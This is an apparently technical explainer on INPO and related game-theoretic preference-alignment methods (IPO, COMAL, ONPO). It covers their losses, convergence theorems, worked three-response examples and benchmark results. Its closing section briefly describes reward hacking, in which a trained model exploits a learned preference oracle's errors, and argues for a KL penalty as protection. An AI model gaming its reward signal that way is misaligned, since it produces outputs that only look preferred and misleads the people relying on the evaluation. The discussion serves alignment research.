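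When the oracle is a preference model that outputs probabilities, the trainer can remove the randomness of the verdicts. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this for a close relative of INPO by training on each pair in both orders and weighting the two losses by the probability that the preference model assigns to each outcome. With a squared loss, this amounts to replacing the label with its mean, which leaves the minimizer unchanged. In the example, the loss would then start at 0.135 and end at 0.086, and the remaining loss would come only from the conflict between pairs.

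INPO may not fully escape the noise that makes direct estimates of the win rates so risky at small η. If a model stored a separate number for every response, the gain would be slight, because each response's score would be an average over the comparisons it took part in, with about the same error as an explicit estimate from those comparisons. Zhang and colleagues say only that avoiding the estimates may help prevent the damage caused by estimation errors. The practical advantage is that the trainer needs no repeated comparisons for any particular response and can leave the averaging to the network, which has to treat similar prompts and responses alike.

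That is also a weak point, because the proof assumes that each response is compared with the full range of opponents. If a sampled response appears in only one pair, there are no other labels for it to average over, and a model with enough capacity could fit the raw label of 1/(2η). How close the result comes to the mirror-descent step then depends on how well the network averages across similar responses and how soon training stops, neither of which appears in the derivation.

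A finite sample can also leave the policy undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data. Any policy with the right ratio between the other two minimizes the loss. Suppose the sample in the running example contained only comparisons of A with B, with A winning 80% of them. The best-fitting odds of A over B would be 3.04. The policy (0.6, 0.198, 0.202) has these odds, but so does (0.3, 0.099, 0.601). Under the second policy, the usual winner A is less likely than it was under the reference policy, and the probability of C has tripled. With real responses, almost everything the model could write is missing from the data, as C is here.

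### The first round is IPO

In the first round the two fixed log-ratios in h_t merge, because the current policy is still the reference policy, and the loss is

average over pairs of [log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2η)]²

This is the IPO loss, with η in place of IPO's τ. IPO was designed for a fixed set of comparisons whose responses come from some policy μ, which may be a different model. Its solution is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/η), which is the best response to μ with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In INPO's first round, μ is the reference policy.

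Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first posted IPO in October 2023, without framing it as a game. They were concerned that DPO's KL penalty can stop having any effect. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the first always wins, DPO's loss, −log σ(τ h), keeps falling as h grows, so it drives the first response's probability to 1 at any value of τ. A squared loss has a finite target and rises again when h exceeds it. In this example, the first response has a win rate of 0.75 against an even mixture of the two, and the second has 0.25, so at η = 0.5 the target is 1 nat and the first response ends with a probability of 73%.

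The IPO paper also trained small three-response policies on a data set with one recorded win for each pair. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the response that won both its comparisons, at every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. These are toy problems, and the benefit depends on the setting. At η = 0.005, for example, the target in the two-response case is 100 nats, which is finite but leaves the losing response with no realistic chance of appearing.

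The choice of loss also matters for the equilibrium. If one of two responses wins 80% of the time, its average win rate against any opponent is 0.3 higher than the other's, and IPO shifts the log-odds by 0.3/τ. DPO instead shifts them by the difference in Bradley–Terry rewards divided by τ, or 1.39/τ. Calandriello and colleagues studied training that minimizes either loss on fresh pairs continually drawn from the model. With the IPO loss, the only policy that training leaves unchanged is the Nash policy of the regularized game. With the DPO loss and two responses, training leaves that policy unchanged only if the oracle has no preference between the responses.

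Online IPO, the method of Calandriello and colleagues, keeps only the reference policy in the log-ratio and updates the sampling policy during training. INPO holds the sampling policy fixed for a round and minimizes the loss on that round's pairs. This difference explains why INPO needs the current policy in h_t. If a trainer fully minimized the online IPO loss on pairs from π_t before drawing new ones, the result would be the greedy best reply, and repeating this can cycle forever. Online IPO avoids this by taking a small gradient step between samples. Calandriello and colleagues proved that this step points, on average, in the same direction as a gradient step in self-play. They did not prove that the steps reach the equilibrium, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the gap in the earlier work.

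*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimizing the IPO loss on pairs from μ performs one mirror-descent step against μ in the unregularized game, starting from the policy in the log-ratio, and that minimizing INPO's loss does the same in the regularized game. Repeating IPO with the latest model as the new reference policy each time is therefore equivalent to running INPO with τ = 0.

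### Pairs from another source

Nothing in the proof requires the sampling policy to be the current one. If both responses are independent draws from some other policy μ, the same argument goes through with P(y ≻ μ) in place of P(y ≻ π_t). The fitted policy is then

π(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ μ)/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_t(y)^(1−τ/η)

Suppose that in the first round of the example the trainer reuses old comparisons from a model that answered C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. The update would then be a step from the current policy against the wrong opponent, the old model. B has a win rate of 0.63 against that model, the highest of the three answers. INPO's loss on these pairs would raise B's probability from 0.3 to 0.375, when it should fall to 0.238. "Always A" would beat the resulting policy 59.4% of the time, so the duality gap in the unregularized game would grow from 0.14 to 0.187. With pairs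 from the current policy, the gap shrinks to 0.104.

Calandriello and colleagues deliberately changed the opponent in IPO-MD, a variant of online IPO that draws both responses from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, with weight β on the reference policy. Training then settles at a best reply to the mixture, and the mixture is the Nash policy of a regularized game with a heavier penalty, τ/(1 − β), which is a third larger than τ at β = 0.25. Sampling exactly from the mixture is infeasible for a language model, so they mixed the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. Zhang and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to sample from the current policy alone. The available evidence suggests that they lose little by doing so. On a summarization task with a 770-million-parameter model, online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5%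 of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training runs.

The replacement fails when the two responses in a pair come from different policies. A response that comes mostly from one policy is compared mostly with responses from the other. The fit then mixes results against the two policies in proportions that vary by response, so it no longer corresponds to a step against any single policy.

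Nan and colleagues face this problem because they want to compare responses from earlier policies with responses from a separate exploring policy. They return to the loss with win rates, L_t, which has the right minimizer for pairs from any source that covers all the responses, but they must then estimate the win rates. Their theoretical algorithm compares every stored response with fresh draws from the current policy, and the number of samples in round t grows like t³. The version they use on a language model needs only four comparison responses per prompt. INPO's loss avoids estimating win rates only if the two responses are independent draws from one policy. Zhang and colleagues relax this condition in their own experiments by training on the best and worst of eight responses.

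## What is proved about convergence

Zhang and colleagues proved that INPO approaches the Nash policy of the regularized game, both on average over a run and in its last policy. Their proofs concern the exact mirror-descent update, which training on a finite set of comparisons can only approximate. They left the finite-sample case to future work. Nan and colleagues have since constructed an example in which the number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ.

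### The average policy

For any fixed rival π, the standard analysis of online mirror descent gives

Regret against π ≤ η · KL(π ‖ π_1) + (1/η) · Σ_t G_t²

where G_t is the largest entry, in absolute value, of the gradient in round t. If η is large, the steps are small, and the algorithm takes a long time to catch up with a rival far from its starting point. If η is small, it overreacts to each round's opponent.

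Let D be the largest KL divergence between any policy and the starting policy, and suppose no log-ratio log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)] exceeds B in absolute value. The gradient combines a win rate, which is at most 1, with τ times a log-ratio, so G_t is at most a small multiple of max(Bτ, 1). Lemma 2 of the INPO paper sets η = max(Bτ, 1) · √(T/D) to balance the two terms, so the regret is at most a constant times max(Bτ, 1) · √(TD).

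The duality gap of the average policy (the uniform mixture of a run's policies) is at most 2·Regret(T)/T. Combined with the regret bound, this gives Theorem 3, which bounds the gap by a constant times max(Bτ, 1) · √(D/T). Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The prescribed η also grows with √T, so a longer run needs smaller steps.

To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to keep every model from the run and pick one at random for each response. Liu and colleagues note that serving many language models at once is inefficient, and they know of nobody who has done it. Developers instead use the last policy, which Theorem 3 does not cover. In a game with cycles, the average can converge while the individual policies keep circling.

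### The last policy

Theorem 4 covers the last policy. With C = max(Bτ, 1), one exact update satisfies

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − τ/η) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + 8C²/η²

π⋆ is the Nash policy of the regularized game. Each round multiplies the remaining divergence between π⋆ and the current policy by a factor below 1, then adds an error that depends on the step size.

The proof starts from the form of the update, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(δ(y)), where δ(y) = −g_t(y)/η, and then rescales. A lemma that Munos and colleagues proved for their own algorithm gives

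KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + Σ_y [π_t(y) − π⋆(y)] · δ(y) + 2 · max_y |δ(y)|²

The middle term compares how the current policy and the Nash policy score on the straight-line approximation. If the Nash policy scores better, the term is negative and the update moves toward it. Substituting the gradient, and using the fact that a policy beats itself half the time, turns the middle term into

(1/η) · [1/2 − J(π⋆, π_t)] − (τ/η) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t)

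The Nash policy scores at least one half against every opponent, so the bracket is zero or negative and can only lower the bound. Dropping it leaves the contraction by τ/η and the lemma's last term, which arises because the step is finite. Each entry of the gradient is at most 2C in absolute value, so |δ(y)| is at most 2C/η, and the last term is at most 8C²/η².

The contraction comes entirely from the KL penalty. With τ = 0 the factor is 1, and the argument gives no convergence.

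If η stays constant, the bound does not go to zero. It levels off at 8C²/(ητ), where each round's contraction only offsets the new error. Zhang and colleagues remove this floor by shrinking the steps, with η_t = τ(t+2)/2. The contraction factor is then t/(t+2), the error is 32C²/(τ²(t+2)²), and induction on t gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1))

This is the paper's claimed 1/T rate for the last iterate. The schedule starts at η = τ, where the update is the greedy best reply, and then raises η, which makes the steps smaller. It reaches η = 3τ at t = 4. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept η fixed at 3τ.

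### Are the log-ratios bounded?

Both theorems assume that a bound B exists. Zhang, Yu and colleagues object to this assumption, and to a regret bound that grows in proportion to B, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Six of that paper's eight authors also wrote the INPO paper. Their newer method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), drops the KL penalty from the game, and its analysis does not need B. Liu and colleagues also consider the assumption strong, and for their own method they assume only that some unregularized Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce.

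The objection is fair to the theorems as Zhang and colleagues stated them, but exact updates satisfy the assumption automatically. Write r_t(y) for log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)]. Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting one response from another gives

r_{t+1}(y) − r_{t+1}(y') = (1 − τ/η) · [r_t(y) − r_t(y')] + [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)]/η

Training starts at the reference policy, where every r is zero. Each round shrinks the old difference by the factor 1 − τ/η and adds at most 1/η, because two win rates differ by at most 1. Unrolling the recursion produces a geometric series:

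|r_t(y) − r_t(y')| ≤ (1/η) · [1 + (1 − τ/η) + (1 − τ/η)² + …] = 1/τ

This requires τ ≤ η, since otherwise the factor would be negative. A policy cannot make every response more likely than under the reference policy, or every response less likely, so the values of r cannot all be positive or all be negative. If the largest and smallest values differ by at most 1/τ, every value is therefore within 1/τ of zero.

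So B = 1/τ, which makes both Bτ and C equal to 1 (for τ up to 1). Both theorems then hold without the assumption and no longer depend on B. The argument also holds when η changes between rounds, as long as η never falls below τ.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026), which shares two authors with INPO, proves a version of this for two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1, where the bound is 2/τ because payoffs can differ by 2. It then proves the 1/T rate for the last iterate with the same step schedule and no assumption about log-ratios. When it converts that result into a duality gap, the optimization error shrinks as 1/√T. Theorem 4 therefore looks faster than Theorem 3 partly because it measures a different quantity.

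The bound of 1/τ is loose. In the three-response game with τ = 1/6, the bound is 6 nats, but the log-ratios at the regularized Nash policy range only from −0.71 to 0.24. The bound also holds only for exact updates, not for a trained network.

### Exponential convergence

The 1/T rate is not the best possible. The proof of Theorem 4 uses the largest gradient that could occur to bound the error in every round. The Nash policy is a fixed point of the update, so a run that started there would never move, but the bound would still add 8C²/η² in each round. Proofs in which the error term depends on how far the policy moves avoid this.

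Liu and colleagues gave such a proof for COMAL, a method that uses the same regularized update as its inner loop. In INPO's notation, their Theorem 2 requires

η ≥ τ + 1/(2τ)

Under this condition, the KL divergence from the Nash policy is multiplied by at most 1 − τ/(2η) each round, with no error term, and η can stay fixed throughout the run. Convergence is therefore exponential, so each further digit of accuracy takes a fixed number of extra rounds, whereas at a 1/T rate each digit multiplies the total number of rounds by ten.

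Nan and colleagues give a sharper version. If η ≥ τ + 1/(4τ), the contraction factor is 1 − τ/η, as in Theorem 4, but without the error. The difficulty in any such proof is that each update responds to the previous policy, but the opponent has changed by the end of the step. The effect of this lag is at most half the product of how far the policy has just moved and how far it still is from equilibrium. The penalty for leaving the current policy controls the first distance, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy controls the second. When η is large enough, the two penalties together outweigh the product.

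These conditions must cover the worst possible game. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove a rate that depends on the preferences. Suppose each response gets a score, and the difference between two responses' scores predicts their margin, which is the win rate minus one half. Let s be the largest prediction error under the scores that minimize it. In the three-response game, the margins around the cycle add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, but the score differences must add up to zero. The best scores spread this 0.6 evenly over the three pairs, so s = 0.2.

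In INPO's notation, their Theorem 3.3 requires η ≥ s²/τ, and the divergence then shrinks by a factor of η/(η + τ) per round. Because s is at most 1/2, the strictest requirement is η ≥ 1/(4τ), almost the same as the condition from Nan and colleagues. With s = 0.2, the minimum η is about a sixth of that.

Cycles make s larger, but Bradley–Terry preferences, which have no cycles, also have a positive s when the reward gaps are large, because the logistic curve flattens out and score differences can no longer match the win rates. When the gaps are small, s is close to zero.

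Koriyama and Liang prove this result for a variant of the update that first computes the regularized best reply to the current policy, then updates the current policy against that reply. INPO updates against the current policy, so the faster rate does not automatically carry over. They also show that if s < τ, the pull toward the current policy is unnecessary and repeated best replies converge exponentially. In the three-response game, this guarantees that the greedy method converges for τ above 0.2. It also converges at τ = 1/6, as shown earlier, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

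The same is true of the conditions on η. With τ = 1/6, η must be at least 3.17 for the theorem from Liu and colleagues and 1.67 for the one from Nan and colleagues. The worked example converges even though it uses η = 0.5. Its divergence from the regularized Nash policy starts at 0.063 nats and falls to 0.029, 0.014 and 0.007 over the first three rounds. Theorem 4 adds an error of 32 nats per round in this example, about 500 times the initial divergence.

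All of these rates concern the regularized game. In the unregularized game, "optimistic" updates, which use the previous round's win rates to anticipate the next opponent, can converge exponentially to a Nash policy. The ONPO paper shows this when the Nash policy is unique, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows it when some Nash policy gives every response positive probability.

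### The bounds at the experimental settings

The INPO experiments ran three rounds with η = 0.005 and τ = η/3, or about 0.00167. The reference policy has no KL penalty of its own, so its score against the Nash policy is its win probability plus τ · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref). That score is at most 1/2, so the divergence before training is at most 1/(2τ), or 300 nats.

With C = 1, the error term in Theorem 4 is 8/0.005² = 320,000 nats per round, more than 1,000 times this starting divergence. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, can replace the 8 with 1/2, but the error term is still 20,000 nats per round. The shrinking-step schedule is no better over a short run. For the same τ, its bound is 2.9 million nats after three rounds and takes more than 38,000 rounds to fall below 300.

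The bound for the average policy is just as uninformative. At η = 0.005, the gradient term alone adds 400 to the bound on the duality gap, while the reference policy's gap is at most 1.

The exponential results do not apply to the experiments, because the steps are too large. For this τ, the theorem from Liu and colleagues requires η to be at least 300, so the step 1/η can be at most 1/300. The experiments use 1/η = 200, which is 60,000 times larger. The condition from Nan and colleagues permits a step twice as large, but the experiments still exceed it by a factor of 30,000. Using the permitted steps would be impractical. At η = 300, the guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/360,000 per round, so halving the divergence could take about 250,000 rounds. At η = 150, using the sharper result, it could take about 62,000.

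Since the conditions are not necessary, missing them by a wide margin does not prove that a run will fail. In the three-response game, however, exact updates at the experimental settings do fail:

| After round | Response with more than 99.9% of the probability | Strongest rival | Rival's win rate | Duality gap, unregularized game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 60% | 0.20 |
| 2 | C | B | 70% | 0.40 |
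| 3 | C | B | 70% | 0.40 |
| 4 | B | A | 80% | 0.60 |

The reference policy's gap was 0.14, so all these policies are easier to exploit than the model before training. More rounds would not help, because for this τ, exact updates near the equilibrium spiral inward only if η is above about 3, 600 times the value in the experiments. With a smaller η, each update overshoots by more than the KL penalty can correct.

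The example has a strong cycle, but large steps can be harmless without one. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is the best reply to every opponent, so a large step toward it is always in the right direction. How much the step size matters for a language model therefore depends partly on how cyclic the oracle's preferences are.

The convergence guarantee also depends on how close training brings the model to the exact minimizer of the loss. Stopping well short of it may keep a run stable, but the theorems no longer apply to the resulting policy.

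The theorems justify the form of INPO's update by showing that it has the right fixed point and, with small enough steps, converges there from the reference policy. They don't guarantee anything about three rounds at η = 0.005, so the evidence for those runs has to come from how the trained models perform.

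## What the pull toward the reference policy does, and what it costs

INPO's update pulls each new policy toward the current policy with weight η and toward the reference policy with weight τ. The current policy changes during training and the reference policy does not, so in a long run only τ limits how far the model can move from the reference policy. But τ also changes the policy that training converges to, and some other policies can beat it more than half the time. Two later methods therefore drop the fixed pull toward the reference policy.

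### A fading record of past opponents

The argument that keeps the log-ratios bounded also shows what the model remembers. Each round multiplies the old log-ratio by 1 − τ/η and adds the latest win rate divided by η. Following this back to the first round, where every log-ratio is zero, gives

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_ref(y)] = (1/η) · Σ_{s=1}^{t} (1 − τ/η)^(t−s) · P(y ≻ π_s) + constant

The constant is the same for every response, so each policy is the reference policy reweighted by how well each response did against all earlier policies, with older results counting for less. In the experiments, τ is a third of η. The latest win rate counts in full, the one before it counts two-thirds, the one before that four-ninths, and one from five rounds before the latest 13%. With τ = 0, every round counts equally.

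Suppose one response's win rate stays ten percentage points above another's throughout a run at η = 0.005. Without the penalty, the log-odds between them shift by 20 nats each round, for a total of 60 after three rounds and 200 after ten. With τ = η/3, the total shift is 20 nats after one round, 33 after two and 42 after three, and it levels off at 60. After three rounds, the penalty has reduced the total shift by only 30%.

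This levelling off leads back to the Nash policy of the regularized game, π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ). Once the opponents stop changing, the discounted weights add up to η/τ. Multiplying P(y ≻ π⋆) by this sum and dividing by η gives the exponent, P(y ≻ π⋆)/τ.

At the value of τ used in the experiments, about 0.00167, the pull toward the reference policy only weakly limits where the model can end up. The gap between two responses' log-ratios is capped at 1/τ, or 600 nats. Spread over a 500-token response, that is 1.2 nats per token, enough to make every token more than three times as likely. Few pairs would come near the cap, since one response would have to win every comparison and the other lose every one. But at equilibrium, even a one-percentage-point difference in win rate produces a gap of 6 nats, which multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 400 relative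 to the reference policy.

Zhang and colleagues searched over five values of η, from 0.002 to 0.1, and set τ to a third of η rather than tuning it separately. The cap fell from 1,500 nats to 30 over that range, so changing η changed both the step size and the policy that training moves toward.

### Does the penalty improve the model?

To measure the penalty's effect, Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with τ = 0. They tested the models on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed rival, and AlpacaEval adjusts this rate for answer length. In MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10.

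| Oracle used in training | Penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | none | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| Reward model | τ = η/3 | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Preference model | none | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Preference model | τ = η/3 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The penalty comes out ahead in all six comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they call this a clear margin. Each row is a single trained model, so the table contains only two independent comparisons, and the penalty would win both a quarter of the time even if it had no effect. The gaps are also close to the variation between runs. When Nan and colleagues trained INPO three times on a similar model, the standard deviation on Arena-Hard was 1.9 points, more than either gap in the table. The ONPO paper by Zhang and colleagues reports new INPO results, with the same starting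 model and preference model, of 44.2 on AlpacaEval, 37.0 on Arena-Hard and 8.28 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval score is 1.6 points above the original result, and the MT-Bench score is below the original score without the penalty.

The comparison is also confounded because removing the penalty makes the model move further. If win rates stay fixed, three rounds shift the log-odds by 3/η times the difference in win rates without the penalty and 2.11/η times with it, so the shift is 42% larger without it. The paper mentions no second search for the best η at τ = 0. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from the smaller total shift, which a larger η could also have produced.

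Longer runs give better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for up to 42 rounds with INPO and with iterative IPO (INPO with τ = 0), using η = 0.002 for both. Iterative IPO improved faster at first, as the unrolled formula predicts. After six rounds it began to fall behind, and its responses grew rapidly longer. The best INPO model beat the best iterative IPO model in 55.3% of comparisons.

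The preference model that supplied the training labels also judged this test. A policy that had learned to exploit that model would have scored well, so the result points to unstable training in iterative IPO more than to exploitation. Even with the penalty, INPO's win rates started to fall after about 30 rounds.

### The equilibrium that can lose

The unregularized Nash policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time, a property Liu and colleagues call "robust alignment." Their main objection to INPO is that the regularized Nash policy lacks this guarantee.

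The size of the shortfall follows from the equation for π⋆. Its logarithm makes P(y ≻ π⋆) equal to τ · log[π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant. To find the constant, average both sides over responses drawn from π⋆. A policy beats itself half the time, and the average log-ratio is the KL divergence, so

P(y ≻ π⋆) = 1/2 + τ · (log[π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)] − KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref))

A response therefore beats π⋆ exactly when training has raised its log-probability by more than the average. Such responses are better than the rest by the oracle's standard, but the penalty stopped their probabilities from rising further.

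In the three-response game with τ = 1/6, the regularized Nash policy is (0.597, 0.148, 0.255). The probability of C rises from 0.2 under the reference policy to 0.255, an increase of 0.243 nats in log probability, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.063. Multiplying the difference between these two numbers by τ gives 0.030, so a rival that always answers C beats the regularized policy 53% of the time. The policy's gap in the unregularized game is 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the reference policy, so solving the regularized game closes a little over half of the gap.

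A bound for any rival policy π comes from the equilibrium condition J(π⋆, π) ≥ 1/2. Writing out J and rearranging gives

P(π ≻ π⋆) ≤ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref)]

The rival's advantage is at most τ for each extra nat of distance from the reference policy, compared with π⋆. This bound is loose. For "always C" it allows 76%, but the true figure is 53%. Averaging the exact formula over the rival's responses shows that the slack is τ · KL(π ‖ π⋆), which is large for a rival that always gives the same answer.

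How much this matters depends on τ. At the experimental value of 0.00167, "always C" would beat the regularized Nash policy of the three-response game only 50.1% of the time. The reference policy gives every response in that game a substantial probability, so no competing policy can be far from it.

A language model can move much further from the reference policy. At the same τ, a policy 30 nats further from the reference than π⋆ can beat π⋆ at most 55% of the time, but the bound allows one 300 nats further away to win every time. A kind of response might beat everything else the model writes, yet have probability e^(−400) under the reference policy. If π⋆ otherwise stays near the reference policy, the formula raises the response's log-probability by about 300 nats. Its probability is then still only e^(−100), so the model will never produce it. The penalty blocks the response whether it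 is a real improvement, which is a loss, or a trick that fools the oracle, which is a benefit.

### Moving the reference policy

Liu and colleagues keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. In their Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm (COMAL), an inner loop solves the regularized game using INPO or another suitable method. An outer loop then makes the solution the new reference policy and restarts the inner loop from there.

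If the outer loop stops changing the policy, the solution equals its reference policy. Every log-ratio in the formula for P(y ≻ π⋆) is then zero, so every response the model can produce wins against π⋆ exactly half the time, and π⋆ is a Nash policy of the unregularized game.

The same formula shows that the outer loop makes progress. Let π_k be the reference policy in outer round k, π_{k+1} the solution of that round's game, and ν a Nash policy of the unregularized game. Rearranged, the formula becomes

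log[π_{k+1}(y)/π_k(y)] = (P(y ≻ π_{k+1}) − 1/2)/τ + KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k)

Averaging over responses drawn from the Nash policy ν turns the left side into KL(ν ‖ π_k) − KL(ν ‖ π_{k+1}), the fall in the divergence from ν. The first term on the right cannot be negative, because ν wins at least half the time against any opponent. The divergence from ν therefore falls by at least KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) for any τ, even if the trainer changes τ between rounds.

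The table shows three outer rounds in the example with τ = 1/6, each solved exactly.

| Outer round | Policy (A, B, C) | KL(ν ‖ policy) | Strongest rival | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.225 | A | 57.0% |
| 1 | 0.597, 0.148, 0.255 | 0.162 | C | 53.0% |
| 2 | 0.581, 0.081, 0.338 | 0.131 | C | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.506, 0.056, 0.438 | 0.108 | C | 53.9% |

The divergence falls in every outer round, but the strongest rival does better against the second policy than against the first. This happens because the policies spiral in toward (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), and B becomes too rare on the way. A developer who stopped COMAL after two outer rounds would have a more exploitable model than one who stopped after one.

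A smaller τ makes each outer round more effective but each inner game harder to solve. Near the equilibrium of this game, an outer round at τ = 1/6 removes about 26% of the remaining divergence, and a single INPO round with the best choice of η removes about 74% of what remains in the inner game. At τ = 0.01, the outer round removes about 99% and the INPO round about 1%.

Theorem 1 of the COMAL paper states that the policies converge to a Nash policy of the unregularized game, but it gives no rate and relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the inner loop solves every regularized game exactly. The second is that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. Any response with positive probability under a Nash policy must win exactly half the time against that policy, so the second assumption fails if the starting model can produce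 even one response that usually loses to the Nash policy, such as a string of gibberish. Any real language model can produce such responses. The argument that the divergence falls is more robust, because it only requires that the starting model can produce every response that ν can.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a game with three responses, a, b and c, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The unique Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and using exact win rates, mirror descent without a penalty moved away from the Nash policy, while COMAL converged to it.

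They then gave each method only the oracle's verdicts, with enough samples to make noise unimportant. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time, and iterative IPO cycled too. INPO converged, but not to the Nash policy, which COMAL reached. The experiment confirms the theory in a case built to satisfy its assumptions. It also makes INPO's bias easy to see, but the bias would be hard to see at a small enough τ. With the starting policy as the reference and τ = 0.00167, the strongest rival to INPO's solution would win only 50.1% of the time in this game too.

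When testing COMAL on the Qwen2 model, Liu and colleagues moved the reference policy after 12 rounds, when INPO's progress had stalled. COMAL's best model beat INPO's in 51.3% of comparisons, too small a margin to show that either is better. However, their ICLR 2026 abstract reports win rates of at least 56.8% against every other method on larger models.

### Anticipating the opponent

ONPO drops the penalty and controls the cycling in another way. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the assumption about log-ratios and to keep the guarantee of winning at least half the time.

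Plain mirror descent without a penalty spirals outward because each step lags behind the opponent. ONPO predicts the next opponent instead, and its prediction is that the next opponent will resemble the last one. It keeps two policies, the one that generates responses, π_t, and an auxiliary policy, ρ_t. Both start as the supervised fine-tuned model. With η again as the weight on staying close, each round makes two updates:

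ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_{t+1}(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η)

The auxiliary policy reflects the results observed so far. The second update adds the latest win rates again, as a forecast of the next round. The following round starts from ρ_{t+1}, so errors in the forecast are not carried forward. Unrolling the two updates shows that ONPO counts the latest round twice and every earlier round once. The table compares the weights that four methods give to each round's win rates after three rounds, in units of 1/η.

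| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total weight in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy best reply (τ = η) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| INPO (τ = η/3) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 |
| Mirror descent without a penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| ONPO | 1 | 1 | 2 | unlimited |

INPO and ONPO both give more weight to recent opponents, so the model moves away sooner from a response it used to favour once that response starts to lose. INPO does this by discounting older rounds, which also biases its equilibrium toward the reference policy. ONPO does not discount them, so any lasting difference in win rates keeps accumulating, and the process can settle only where all the responses in use do equally well. In the three-response game at η = 0.5, once the policy is close to the equilibrium, its distance from it grows by about 2% per round under plain mirror descent without a penalty and shrinks by about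 2% per round under ONPO.

Each update becomes a regression on preference pairs in the same way as before. The loss is

average over pairs of [log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(ρ(y_w)/ρ(y_l)) − 1/(2η)]²

where ρ is the auxiliary policy from which the update starts. This is the IPO loss with ρ as the reference policy. Both updates use the same pairs, drawn from π_t, so ONPO needs no more oracle queries than INPO but trains twice per round.

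Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain mirror descent. The improvement comes from self-play. The forecast is wrong only by as much as the opponent has changed, and the opponent is the model itself, which changes slowly. Exponential convergence of the last policy requires a unique Nash policy and an η of at least 8 in INPO's notation.

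Real runs meet neither condition. If the oracle does not distinguish between two paraphrases, there is more than one Nash policy. The ONPO experiments used values of η from 0.005 to 0.015, which are 500 to 1,600 times too small for the theorem. Like INPO, ONPO works in practice with step sizes that its theory does not cover.

The December 2025 result from Chen and colleagues does not require a unique Nash policy. It instead uses COMAL's assumption that some Nash policy gives every response positive probability. They study the same two-part update under its older name, optimistic multiplicative weights, and prove that it converges exponentially after an initial period of oscillation. When there are several equilibria, they show that the method reaches the Nash policy ν with the smallest divergence KL(ν ‖ π_1) from the starting policy π_1, a target that stays the same throughout the run. The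 starting policy therefore influences the result without a penalty, by determining which equilibrium the method reaches rather than biasing it away from all of them.

The assumption is as unrealistic here as it is for COMAL. The proven rate is also too slow to be useful in practice, because it scales with the cube of the smallest probability in the Nash policy. If there are 10^500 possible responses, that probability is at most 10^(−500) and its cube at most 10^(−1500). Chen and colleagues believe their rates are not tight.

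In Chen and colleagues' simulated games with 10 and 100 responses, their method kept approaching equilibrium, while methods with a penalty levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty's weight. Methods that fit a loss by repeated gradient steps within each round, including ONPO, failed to converge when limited to ten steps per round. INPO also fits a loss this way. Chen and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test their method on a language model.

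### Protection from the oracle's mistakes

The unregularized Nash policy is the right target only if the oracle is accurate. COMAL and ONPO aim for the equilibrium of the oracle's preferences, and in most training runs the oracle is a neural network that imitates people imperfectly. Reward hacking occurs when a model finds responses that win because of the oracle's errors. Collecting new verdicts every round does not prevent this, because the same network makes the same errors. The case for a positive τ is that the reference policy rarely produces such responses, so a model kept close to it should rarely produce them too.

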